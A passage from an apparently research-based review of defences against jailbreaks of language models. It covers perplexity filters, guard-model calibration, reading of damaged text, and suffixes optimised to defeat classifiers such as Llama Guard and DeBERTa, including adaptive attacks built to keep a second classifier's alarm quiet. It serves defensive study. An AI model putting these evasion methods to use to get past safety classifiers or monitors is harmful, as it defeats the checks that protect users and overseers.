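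Two of the methods did worse when they were adapted to account for the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model can provide a poor signal for the search while remaining vulnerable to texts found without the defence. Lower numbers in the last column are therefore weak evidence of protection. An attacker could use whichever version of each method worked better, which gives success rates of 75.0%, 97.8% and 99.8%.

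The drop for Actor Critic is harder to explain, because its fluent texts should pass the filter. The best texts in the first two columns come from separate searches with very different numbers of queries, so some of the difference may not be due to perplexity.

In early work, Jain and colleagues also argued that defences for language models could be worthwhile even if attackers could eventually defeat them, because searching for a suffix took so much computation. In the Gemini tests, however, TAP needed only 1,080 queries to find its best text with the filter in place. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, a highly successful text cost less than $10 to create. The attacks have different goals, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an attacker can avoid the suffix search by writing in natural language.

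### Attacks written in fluent text

There have always been attacks that aren't garbled. Alon and Kamfonas also collected 79 jailbreak prompts that people had written for GPT-4. These had perplexities similar to those of ordinary text, and the two-number classifier caught none of the 23 in the test set.

Filters also gave attackers a reason to avoid garbled text. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that methods producing low-perplexity prompts attracted more attention because many defences flag high perplexity. In 2023, the filter was hard to evade because optimised suffixes were hard to make fluent, but that difficulty proved temporary. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), newer suffixes had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for GCG suffixes under the same three models. A whole-prompt filter with a threshold of 1,000 missed the newer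 suffixes but still stopped most GCG attacks.

The threshold of 1,000 came from Alon and Kamfonas, who measured perplexity with GPT-2, while the filter in *Logit-Gap Steering* used a small Llama model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) warns that perplexity values are not comparable across language models, so 1,000 may be a stricter limit in one system than in another. This does not affect the comparison between 23 and 29,885, because the same models produced both figures.

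In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences using what they call semantic jailbreaks, attacks that rely on meaning rather than unusual strings. These typically set up a role-play or hypothetical scenario that seems to call for a harmful answer. They ran 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, on six openly available models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter used a sliding window of ten tokens and five threshold settings.

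This gave 3,000 records, none of which exceeded the perplexity threshold. The attack succeeded in 346 of them (11.5%). The paper also says that a separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records, but none of these exceeded the perplexity threshold.

The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each repeated for all 30 combinations of model and threshold, and the detector flagged none of them. IBM's Granite 4.1 accounts for 260 of the 346 successful attacks, while two of the six models resisted every attack. The 11.5% success rate therefore mainly measures how well the models refuse harmful requests. The difference from the 13.3% success rate without any defence does not show that perplexity detection helped, since it never flagged anything.

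The choice of prompts also made a low detection rate almost certain. Pratap and colleagues define a semantic jailbreak partly by its perplexity, which must lie in the range of ordinary text, so a filter that looks for values outside this range should find nothing. The audit is still useful because it shows that such prompts are easy to collect and that some of them work on current models. Pratap and colleagues report that the attacks' perplexity was at or below that of harmless prompts, so a lower threshold would flag much of the harmless traffic before it caught the attacks. They did not measure false positives directly.

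Defenders reply that the filter does work on the attacks it targets. Pratap and colleagues accept this and call their result a deployment failure rather than a design failure. Alon and Kamfonas, who designed the filter, had already reported in 2023 that it missed jailbreaks written by people, and the audit confirmed this. Later tests also support the defenders' reply, since the filter caught most of the garbled attacks on Gemini 1.5 and still stopped most GCG attacks in 2025. The filter also adds little computation because, as Shi and colleagues note, a model that processes the text anyway can supply the probabilities.

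This defence of the filter is convincing for a service that receives many copies of published GCG suffixes. It is weaker for a service whose attackers can choose their method, because they can use fluent attacks, which often require fewer resources.

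## Why a guard model's verdict does not follow perplexity

A guard model's verdict score estimates p(unsafe | text), while perplexity is computed from p(text). A generative guard model such as Llama Guard could supply both numbers, but developers train it for the first, and the software reads out only that one. An extremely improbable string can therefore have no predictable effect on the verdict score.

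### Two probabilities from one network

A guard model classifies a prompt using only its prediction at the last position, where the verdict word comes next, while perplexity depends on its predictions at every position in the prompt.

Fine-tuning also scores only the verdict word. A wrong verdict raises the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, but a badly predicted word in the prompt does not. The network may still carry information about how unusual a prompt is, because it was first trained as a general language model. Fine-tuning could teach it to use that information if unusual prompts in the training data tended to have the same label, but the loss does not require this.

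Bayes' rule shows why even a perfect classifier could ignore perplexity. For a text x,

p(unsafe | x) / p(safe | x) = [p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe)] × [p(unsafe) / p(safe)]

Here p(x | unsafe) is the probability of the text among unsafe texts, and the last factor is the ratio of unsafe to safe texts overall. The overall probability p(x) is the same for both labels, so it cancels.

Suppose safe and unsafe texts are equally common, and a 20-token prompt has a probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁰ among unsafe texts and 1 × 10⁻²⁰ among safe ones. The ratio is 2, so the ideal verdict score is 2/3, and the prompt's perplexity is about 10. Now suppose that garbling makes every token a thousand times less probable under both labels. The perplexity rises to about 10,000, but the ratio and the score don't change.

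Garbling changes the ideal score only if it is more or less common among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. If garbled strings were ten times as common among harmful prompts, a string with no other evidence in it should score 0.91 instead of 0.5. A guard model could learn such a pattern, and garbled text does raise some guard models' scores.

LLaDA-Guard, the rival design by Lek and colleagues, comes closer to using the probability of the text. It hides some of the prompt's tokens and estimates how probable they are under each label. The main term of the training loss can be small even when both probabilities are very low, as long as the correct label has the higher one, so the researchers added a second term that rewards a high probability under the correct label. The verdict still depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. A garbled prompt may be improbable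 under both labels, and the verdict then depends on which label makes it slightly less improbable.

In one test, Lek and colleagues had the same network predict the verdict word directly. Its average F1 score on five benchmarks was about four percentage points lower than with their method, which scores the whole text. This suggests that scoring the whole text works better, although the network had been trained for that method and not for direct prediction. The benchmarks also consist largely of readable text, so the result is weak evidence about garbled prompts.

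### Fluency and harm

Any combination of fluent or garbled and harmless or harmful is possible. The table gives the correct verdict for each combination and the result of a perplexity filter with a suitable threshold:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | A question about feeding a dog (verdict: safe; filter: pass) | A question about poisoning a neighbour's dog (verdict: unsafe; filter: pass) |
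| Garbled | Random letters with no request (verdict: safe; filter: flag) | A badly misspelt question about poisoning the dog (verdict: unsafe; filter: flag) |

The correct verdict depends only on the column, and the filter's result depends only on the row. The verdict and the result can still be correlated in real traffic. On a service under heavy attack with GCG suffixes, most garbled prompts would be harmful, while on a service for programmers, most might be pasted error messages.

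### The argument from training coverage

The difference between the two probabilities explains why a guard model need not flag garbled text. Its verdict on such text will probably also often be unreliable, because developers fine-tune guard models mostly on readable examples. Many decision rules fit those examples equally well but give different verdicts on unreadable text, so training only weakly constrains which verdict the model gives. The model must still answer "safe" or "unsafe", even without a sound basis for either answer.

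The claim about training data holds for the original Llama Guard, whose annotators threw out badly formatted examples. It is less clear for later models. *PL-Guard*, a study of guard models for Polish (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025), notes that WildGuard's training data include adversarial prompts. Meta's guard model for conversations with images also learned from attacks. Its training set includes harmful replies obtained with jailbreaks (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*).

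Training data can contain attacks but little garbled text. A role-play jailbreak is usually fluent, and so is a typical reply to it. Chi and colleagues removed and renumbered hazard categories in the training examples, which does not train the model to interpret garbled words.

Guard models start as general language models trained on web text, which includes plenty of misspellings, code and mixed languages. This probably helps them with common kinds of damaged text. Training on noisy examples can extend the coverage, but some strings will always be unlike anything in the training data, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

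Tests on readable prompts give some support to the claim of weak constraint. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, wrongly flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such word and 12 of 113 with three. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged none of the prompts with one word and one of those with three, so the effect varies between models. If a model relies on such words, the effect of garbling a prompt should depend on whether it leaves them intact.

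Liu and colleagues' tests of blank prompts give more direct evidence. WildGuard gave a single space a verdict score of only 0.005, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive flagged it. However, a blank prompt differs from a garbled request, and a bias towards "safe" happens to produce the right answer for a blank.

Having only two labels would matter less if the verdict score indicated uncertainty. A guard model could give unreadable text a score near 0.5, and an operator could send such prompts to a person or another check. This approach works only if the score reflects how likely the verdict is to be right.

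### Confidence under attack

Liu and colleagues examined how reliable these scores are in nine guard models, using 12 public datasets. All nine models can classify replies, and six can also classify prompts: three versions of Llama Guard, two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard.

Their measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to the label it chooses. To compute the ECE, they sorted N verdicts into 15 groups by confidence, B₁ to B₁₅, and combined the gaps:

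ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but only 75% are right. For the other 20, both confidence and accuracy are 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 percentage points.

For attacks, the researchers used 602 examples from HarmBench, a collection for testing jailbreaks. The prompts come from several methods, including GCG and AutoDAN, which produces fluent text. The table compares the ECE on these examples with the average on the other datasets, in percentage points:

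| Guard model | Prompts, other datasets | Attack prompts | Replies, other datasets | Replies to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 59.6 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 46.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 22.7 | 40.4 | 26.1 | 21.5 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 22.0 | 54.4 | 19.4 | 12.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 34.9 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
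| Average of the six | 21.1 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 20.5 |

The average error more than doubled for prompts but fell slightly for replies. The published average for attack prompts, 54.0, appears to leave out WildGuard. Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks cause a larger distribution shift in prompts than in replies. This fits the training-coverage argument, but the figures combine garbled and fluent attacks, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from garbling.

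A high ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. By the usual definition of F1, WildGuard's score of 92.8% on the attack prompts means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of its 34.9-point ECE. The rest would have to come from correct verdicts with scores near 0.5, unless the researchers obtained the two figures from the model's output in different ways. A score near 0.5 may therefore have been a poor sign that WildGuard's verdict was wrong.

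Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining the models. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores for both labels by a constant, which moves overconfident probabilities closer to 0.5 without changing which label is more probable. It lowered the six models' average ECE on the attack prompts only from 50.8 to 49.1.

Contextual calibration corrects for a model's bias by dividing the probability of each label by its probability for a meaningless input, such as a blank prompt. *UniGuard* (2026) describes the same method as a way to find out whether a guard model is biased toward "safe" or "unsafe". Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a verdict score of 0.095, so the correction has the same effect on its verdicts as lowering the threshold for "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.095.

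On the attack prompts, contextual calibration reduced the average ECE of the six models to 43.9. Part of this improvement may come from flagging more prompts, since the dataset is made up of attacks. Aegis-Guard-Defensive is biased towards "unsafe", so the correction made it flag fewer prompts, and its ECE rose from 40.4 to 54.5. On the other prompt datasets, the correction raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4 to 24.1. Removing a bias measured on a blank input therefore does not reliably improve verdicts on other inputs.

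Later work has found smaller calibration errors on ordinary benchmarks. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models on the same texts. The guard models' ECE averaged 13 points, excluding datasets that overlapped with their training data, while the general-purpose models averaged 20.5. Llama Guard 3 still missed 34.5% of the harmful texts. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models, including their own, on seven benchmarks. The average ECE was 9.5 points for Llama Guard 3, 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own model. *ProbGuard* (2026) makes calibrated risk estimates the goal of training.

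Hu also tested whether low confidence can identify the verdicts that people should review. Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, had an error rate of 17.3% on all its verdicts and 8.4% on the more confident half. For OLMo 2, another general-purpose model, about a quarter of the more confident half were still wrong. Confidence did not identify errors consistently better in the guard models than in the general-purpose models. These tests used mostly readable text, so they do not show whether guard models are less confident about garbled prompts.

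### Damaged text that models can read

The argument from training coverage concerns text that the model cannot read, not text that merely looks like nonsense to a person. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models read heavily damaged text. They wanted to stop students from copying online exam questions into a chat model, so they inserted one, two or three meaningless characters after every character of a problem. Noise then made up at least half of the text, and the tokenizer could not recognise whole words.

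The table shows the share of school mathematics problems that four models solved:

| Model | Clean text | One noise character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Language models can therefore read damaged text, but some do it far better than others. Larger models did better within each family, but the two largest differences in the table are between families, and Llama 3.1 70B did far worse than the smaller Qwen3-30B.

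The researchers then removed the noise and gave the models each problem as a series of single-character tokens. Llama 3.1 70B still solved 88.3% of the problems, so the noise itself caused most of its difficulty. Smaller models had more trouble with single-character tokens alone. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 69.6%, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Many guard models are in this size range.

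Writing out a clean version of the problem before solving it helped. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-30B tried this in 67% of its responses, and Llama 3.1 70B did in 5%. One worked example of the cleaning step raised Qwen3-30B's score from 43.4% to 78.8% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 10.0% to 50.8%. Llama Guard cannot do this step first because its output begins with the verdict.

However, some of the interpretation seems to happen inside the network. When Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version, it produced whole words instead of copying the text character by character. Zhuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had already recovered the meaning. When the model didn't write a clean version, it still answered correctly a third of the time.

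These results do not translate directly into miss rates for guard models, because a guard model may need to recognise only a topic and an intention, not read every number correctly as a mathematics problem requires. However, longer damaged texts were harder to read. When the researchers put a long, irrelevant introduction before the problem and damaged both, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B without its thinking mode fell from 43.4% to 5.2%.

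### Three routes to a false negative

A garbled harmful prompt can pass a guard model for different reasons, and the evidence for each is different:

| Route | What happens | Direct evidence from guard models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost meaning | The guard model does not recover the request from the damaged text | Partial: lower scores on damaged Polish text |
| Unequal reading ability | The chat model recovers the request, but the smaller guard model does not | None in the studies described here |
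| Optimised string | An automated search finds a string that lowers this guard model's verdict score | Yes: Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision |

**Lost meaning.** Krasnodębska and colleagues tested guard models on 900 Polish texts, 700 of them harmful, and on damaged copies of the same texts. Each copy had between 1 and 20 random changes, such as missing accents, typing errors, scanning errors and swapped letters. The table gives the macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels:

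| Model | Original text | Damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned on Polish | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| HerBERT, fine-tuned on Polish | 0.927 | 0.913 |

All five models did worse on the damaged text. The F1 score combines misses with false alarms, so the table does not show how many more harmful texts passed. Polish is not among the eight languages Llama Guard 3 supports, and the results might differ in English.

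The most robust model was HerBERT, a small encoder classifier for Polish. It was trained on the same 6,487 examples as the fine-tuned Llama Guard, so the choice of examples cannot explain its advantage. Among OpenAI's general-purpose models, the larger one was less robust. When the instructions gave only the names of the hazard categories, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.812 to 0.559, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 0.810 to 0.741. The finding that larger models handle damaged mathematics problems better does not fully apply to safety classification.

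Adding two large sets of translated examples to the training data raised HerBERT's score on the original texts to 0.935 but lowered its score on the damaged ones to 0.879. This fits the argument from training coverage, since adding readable examples need not improve verdicts on damaged text. But the same additions improved both of Llama Guard's scores, to 0.938 on the original texts and 0.814 on the damaged ones.

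A guard model's failure to read a request matters most when the chat model can still read and answer it. If neither model understands the text, the false negative does little harm. Companies often choose a guard model much smaller than the chat model to save time and money, which could create a gap in reading ability. The mathematics results make this plausible, since DeepSeek-Reasoner could read text that Llama 3.1 70B could not, and Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Llama Guard 3, which is from the same family.

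The evidence is indirect, because neither Zhuo and colleagues nor Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the same damaged requests on both a guard model and the chat model behind it. For an attack to succeed, the chat model would have to both understand the request and comply with it. HerBERT's results show that a small classifier can cope with light damage, so a smaller model is not necessarily worse at reading damaged text. Checking the chat model's reply offers some protection, since the reply may be in ordinary language even when the prompt is garbled.

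To create an optimised string, an attacker searches for text that makes the guard model answer "safe". The guard model may interpret the original request correctly without that string.

Chi and colleagues tested this on Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta released in 2024 and has since followed with Llama Guard 4. They used GCG on 100 harmful conversations without images and measured how many the guard model labelled "safe":

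| Text to classify | Position of the suffix | Labelled safe without attack | Labelled safe with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Reply | Prompt | 16% | 30% |
| Reply | Reply | 16% | 75% |

In the test, the attacker had full access to the model's weights, which Meta had published, and knew the chat model's harmful reply. Chi and colleagues therefore regard the results as a reasonable upper bound on the risk in practice. Putting a suffix in the reply is especially difficult, because the attacker must either make the chat model produce the exact string or find one that works with any reply.

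The results compare attacked conversations with unchanged ones, not with ones containing a random string of the same length. They show that a search can defeat this guard model, but not that garbled text generally will. A random suffix with the same perplexity might have had little effect on the verdict.

An attack on images produced a similar pattern without any change to the text, so the weakness does not depend on unusual words. Small changes to the pixels of the image in the prompt raised the share of harmful prompts labelled "safe" from 21% to 70%, and the share of harmful replies labelled "safe" from 6% to 22%.

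Chi and colleagues conclude that the model classifies replies mainly by the reply itself and effectively ignores attacks in the prompt. The increase from 16% to 30% suggests that "effectively ignores" is too strong. Lek and colleagues later tested the text-only Llama Guard 3 by pairing the same 250 safe replies first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The share of replies that the model flagged was 20.8 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompt.

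Meta advised checking both prompts and replies, and adding a perplexity filter against GCG attacks. The filter adds information that the verdict score lacks, because a suffix that lowers the score may still be very improbable. Chi and colleagues warn that an attacker could probably get past the filter with a more sophisticated search for a suffix that has both a low verdict score and low perplexity.

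## Garbled text that passes one guard model and triggers another

Chi and colleagues showed that an optimised suffix can defeat a guard model, but they did not test random strings of the same length. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the two on a different classifier and also ran the garbled prompts through several others. Optimised suffixes that got harmful prompts past that first classifier usually failed on the others, and random suffixes caused much less disagreement between classifiers.

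### Four kinds of garbled text

Text can look garbled for at least four reasons:

| Kind | Where the string comes from | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | Chance, such as keys hit at random | Nothing |
| Accidental damage | Typing, scanning or copying errors | The original message, with parts missing |
| Encoding | A fixed rule, such as writing digits for similar letters | The whole message, to a reader who knows the rule |
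| Optimised suffix | A search guided by a particular model's output | Usually nothing to a person |

Of the four kinds of garbled text, only an optimised suffix is shaped by its effect on a particular model. The other three can also change a guard model's verdict, but whether they push it towards safe or unsafe depends on what the model happened to learn about such text. Someone may choose an encoding in the hope that a filter will miss it, but the encoding rule is the same for every message and doesn't depend on the filter's weights.

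A suffix that works is not representative of nonsense in general, because the search that found it discarded many strings that failed. Perplexity does not separate the four kinds of garbled text well, since random tokens, a badly scanned page and a GCG suffix can all have very high perplexity.

### Suffixes aimed at one classifier

Leong published the study in June 2026 and later revised it. The main target was DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder with 86 million parameters that Leong fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. A second encoder, Text-Moderation, had the same architecture, size and fine-tuning data but started from an existing moderation model. The other two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's ShieldGemma (9 billion), are decoders, the type of network that generates text.

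Leong used GCG to find suffixes that lowered DeBERTa's score on harmful prompts, and gave 22 of the successful prompts to all four classifiers. With the suffixes intact, DeBERTa's average score was 0.006. Llama Guard 3's average was about 0.77 and its median was 0.97. It scored 18 of the 22 prompts above 0.5, but its scores ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, so a few prompts passed both classifiers.

The software cut every text to 1,000 characters before scoring it, which removed the suffix from four of the 22 prompts. DeBERTa scored these four prompts at 0.75 or more, as expected for harmful requests without a suffix.

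Leong concludes that the suffixes made Llama Guard rate the prompts as more dangerous, because its average score on a reference set was only 0.05. But the reference set consists of harmless prompts, so the harmful requests alone could explain an average of 0.77. Isolating the effect of the suffixes would require scoring the same 22 prompts without them.

The missing comparison matters because Llama Guard's scores vary widely between sets of harmful prompts. On ten harmful prompts that Leong used elsewhere in the study, its average score without a suffix was 0.057, about the same as on the harmless reference set.

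In another test, Leong did measure changes in Llama Guard's score. None of the 50 suffixes that had worked on DeBERTa moved a prompt from unsafe to safe on Llama Guard 3, although some lowered the score, in one case from about 0.99 to 0.81. With only 50 trials, the true rate of successful transfer could be as high as 7%. Together, the two tests show that text that passes DeBERTa can trigger Llama Guard, but not that the garbling itself raises Llama Guard's score.

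### Random suffixes as a control

In a larger test, Leong used GCG to generate 20-token suffixes for 100 harmful prompts. DeBERTa scored 49 of the resulting prompts below 0.5, including two that had already scored below 0.5 without a suffix. As a control, Leong added 20 random tokens to the same prompts.

The test measures the disagreement between two classifiers, which is the absolute difference between their scores. If DeBERTa gives a prompt 0.01 and Llama Guard gives it 0.97, the disagreement is 0.96. An alarm goes off when the disagreement is higher than it is for 95% of clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs trigger it by design.

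| Suffix | Average disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard 3 | Prompts that triggered the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised against DeBERTa | 0.784 | 37 of 49 (75.5%) |
| Random, same length | 0.213 | 6 of 49 (12.2%) |

The control shows that not just any 20 meaningless tokens would cause this much disagreement. High perplexity alone is unlikely to explain it either, because random tokens are very hard to predict, though the study does not report the perplexity of the suffixes.

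The control does not show that random suffixes leave the scores unchanged, because a suffix that raised both scores by 0.2 would leave the disagreement the same. The alarm rate of 12.2% is above the 5% for clean inputs, but with 49 prompts the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 24%. The two classifiers may also disagree more about harmful prompts than about clean inputs, even without a suffix. Since every prompt in the test contains a harmful request, the results give no false positive rate for harmless nonsense.

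The comparison is also uneven because Leong kept only the optimised suffixes that left DeBERTa's score below 0.5, but did not select the random ones by their effect. A low DeBERTa score produces a large disagreement whenever Llama Guard still flags the request, even if the suffix does not change Llama Guard's score.

Results for the other pairs of classifiers support this explanation. In all three pairs that include DeBERTa, optimised suffixes caused significantly more disagreement than random ones. In the three pairs without DeBERTa, the difference was not significant, with p-values from 0.32 to 0.86. A test with 49 prompts could miss a small effect, but one would expect this pattern if the suffixes mainly affected their target.

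Leong suggests that different tokenizers may help prevent transfer. A random sequence of 20 DeBERTa tokens becomes about 35 tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so a string tuned for one model may be split quite differently by the other. Tokenizer differences cannot be the main reason in every case, because the largest average disagreement, 0.899, was between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which is built on the same base model. A different starting point for fine-tuning was apparently enough to make most of the suffixes fail.

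### The same suffixes on general-purpose models

Leong also asked 20 general-purpose language models to rate the safety risk of the 49 prompts from 0 to 1, both with and without the suffix. The test of 22 prompts lacked this same-prompt comparison, though these 20 models are not guard models. For the typical model, the suffixes changed the average rating by only 0.035.

Some individual ratings changed much more than the averages. In 59 of the 980 combinations of prompt and model (6%), the suffix moved the rating from 0.5 or more to below 0.5. For one prompt, this happened on eight of the 20 models. A suffix optimised against DeBERTa can therefore occasionally work on a very different model.

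The suffixes had the opposite effect on one model, Claude Opus 4.7, which rated the prompts 0.127 higher on average with the optimised suffix and 0.100 higher with a version whose characters Leong had shuffled. The similar increases suggest that the model was probably reacting to odd text in general, not to anything specific to GCG. Five Claude models rated prompts with shuffled suffixes higher than those with optimised ones, while the other 15 models showed no significant difference. A guard model could in principle have learned a similar bias, but these ratings come from general-purpose models following a one-line instruction.

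### Disagreement as an alarm

Because most suffixes fail on classifiers they were not optimised for, an operator can run a second classifier and look for disagreement. For the 49 prompts that passed DeBERTa, the alarm rates were as follows:

| Second classifier | Prompts that triggered the alarm |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 (75.5%) |
| Text-Moderation | 46 (93.9%) |
| Text-Moderation and Llama Guard 3 | 48 (98.0%) |
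| Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma | 48 (98.0%) |

When an alarm from any one of several classifiers counts, false alarms accumulate too. Two classifiers that each falsely flag 5% of clean inputs will together flag between 5% and 10%. Leong did not adjust the thresholds to compensate and chose the best combination using the same 49 prompts, so the 98.0% is probably optimistic.

General-purpose models can also serve as the second classifier. GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts (83.7%) and GPT-5.1 flagged 46 (93.9%). On 1,000 harmless prompts, GPT-4o mini gave seven false positives and GPT-5.1 gave six. These figures use a simpler rule, which flags a prompt when the second model scores it at least 0.5 and DeBERTa scores it below 0.5, so they are not directly comparable with the alarm rates in the table.

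All these suffixes come from an attacker who ignores the second classifier. To test attackers who know about it and have its weights, Leong used copies of a larger DeBERTa model saved at different stages of training. In one attack, GCG searched for a suffix that lowered the average of two copies' scores. Both scores ended below 0.5 for 11 of 20 prompts, but some of these had started there. Of the 13 prompts that both copies had originally flagged, the attack succeeded on six (46%). Suffixes optimised against one copy changed another copy's classification in only 2 of 28 cases.

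A different attack tries to lower the target's score while also keeping disagreement small. It minimises

L = a + λ(b − a)²

Here a is the target's score, b is the second classifier's score, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose b stays at 1 and λ is 2. The derivative of L with respect to a is 1 − 4(1 − a), which is zero at a = 0.75. Lowering a further would increase the disagreement term by more than it would reduce a, so the search stalls with the prompt still flagged. In general, the search stalls when the gap between the scores reaches 1/(2λ).

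In the experiment with λ = 2, the target still flagged 14 of 20 prompts at the end, and the median gap for these prompts was exactly 0.250. With a second pair of DeBERTa copies, the target still flagged only 3 of 10.

The obstacle comes largely from the attacker's own formula. When Leong varied λ on a new set of prompts, the share still flagged fell from 60% at λ = 8 to 25% at λ = 0.5. An attacker could choose a lower λ or lower both scores directly, as in the attack that succeeded on six of 13 prompts. Disagreement between classifiers helps detect suffixes optimised against one of them, but protects much less against an attacker with access to both. Leong did not test a joint attack on DeBERTa and Llama Guard, whose different tokenizers might make the search harder.

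### How quickly changes appear in the scores

Classifiers also differ in how quickly a change in the incoming text shows up in their scores. Leong gave each classifier 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of a different kind. A monitor compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 95% of the earlier scores but only 65% of the recent ones are below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a calibrated threshold.

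Detection latency is the number of new texts that arrive before the alarm. The table gives the averages for three of the five kinds of text. Singlish is a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

| Classifier | Type | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts in Singlish | Prompts with optimised suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 28.4 | 32.2 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | Encoder | 34.6 | 33.2 | 25.3 |
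| Llama Guard 3 | Decoder | 69.6 | 93.9 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma | Decoder | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.7 |

For the two decoders, the alarm came much sooner with suffixes than with paraphrases. DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern, but Text-Moderation did not, so the results do not support a general difference between encoders and decoders. An earlier version of the study reported a significant difference between the two types on suffixes, but it was no longer significant when Leong recomputed the results (adjusted p = 0.077).

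DeBERTa probably responds more slowly to suffixes because the search targeted it. A successful suffix moves DeBERTa's score toward those of harmless prompts, which makes the change harder to detect. When Leong ran the monitor on only the 22 successful prompts, it missed the change in DeBERTa's scores in 38 of 40 runs. With Llama Guard's scores, it detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

Detection latency does not measure a classifier's accuracy. The first 500 prompts are harmless and the new texts are mostly harmful, so a perfect classifier should produce an early alarm, but a poor one can too. If a classifier's scores rose from 0.05 on harmless prompts to 0.45 on harmful ones, the monitor would react quickly, but the classifier would miss every harmful prompt at a threshold of 0.5. A slow alarm may mean that many harmful prompts received low scores, or that scores for harmless prompts were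 already widely spread.

The texts add some uncertainty because 14% to 20% of the paraphrases in a sample were refusals by the model asked to write them. In a smaller test, removing the refusals that Leong could identify lowered Llama Guard's latency from 66.6 to 60.8.

Leong is the study's only author, and all the results on evasion come from attacks on DeBERTa models with at most 50 successful suffixes. The revised version lists nineteen corrections. The earlier version misidentified the main DeBERTa model as a larger one and claimed that suffixes rarely transfer to a second classifier that is very confident. Leong withdrew that claim because 12 of the 14 apparent transfers involved classifiers that had already scored the prompt as safe without the suffix. The main results on disagreement did not change direction, but they need replication with other targets, especially Llama Guard.

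### False positives on harmless text

Other research tests whether classifiers flag unusual but harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared seven prompt-injection detectors on several kinds of prompt.

Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors: a linear classifier that uses counts of words and word pairs, and two encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. Two others are published injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and one called DeBERTa-PI. The last two are Meta's Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million parameters and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. Shire and Kim call both of these general safety classifiers, but only Llama Guard is one, so a low detection rate on injections is not necessarily a failure for it.

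The over-defence test uses 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and system prompts, for example a request to explain a known attack. The researchers took 872 of them from public collections and wrote the other 600 with wording that resembles attacks. For another test, they reformatted 333 of these harmless prompts by wrapping them in JSON (a data format used by software), surrounding them with other text, or adding an opening that resembles a system prompt.

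The obfuscation test contains 405 attacks with digits in place of letters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, or invisible characters. The results were:

| Detector | Obfuscated attacks flagged | Harmless security prompts flagged | Harmless reformatted prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 96.5% | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 98.7% | 38.3% | 81.1% |
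| ProtectAI | 90.6% | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 97.0% | 80.4% | 100% |
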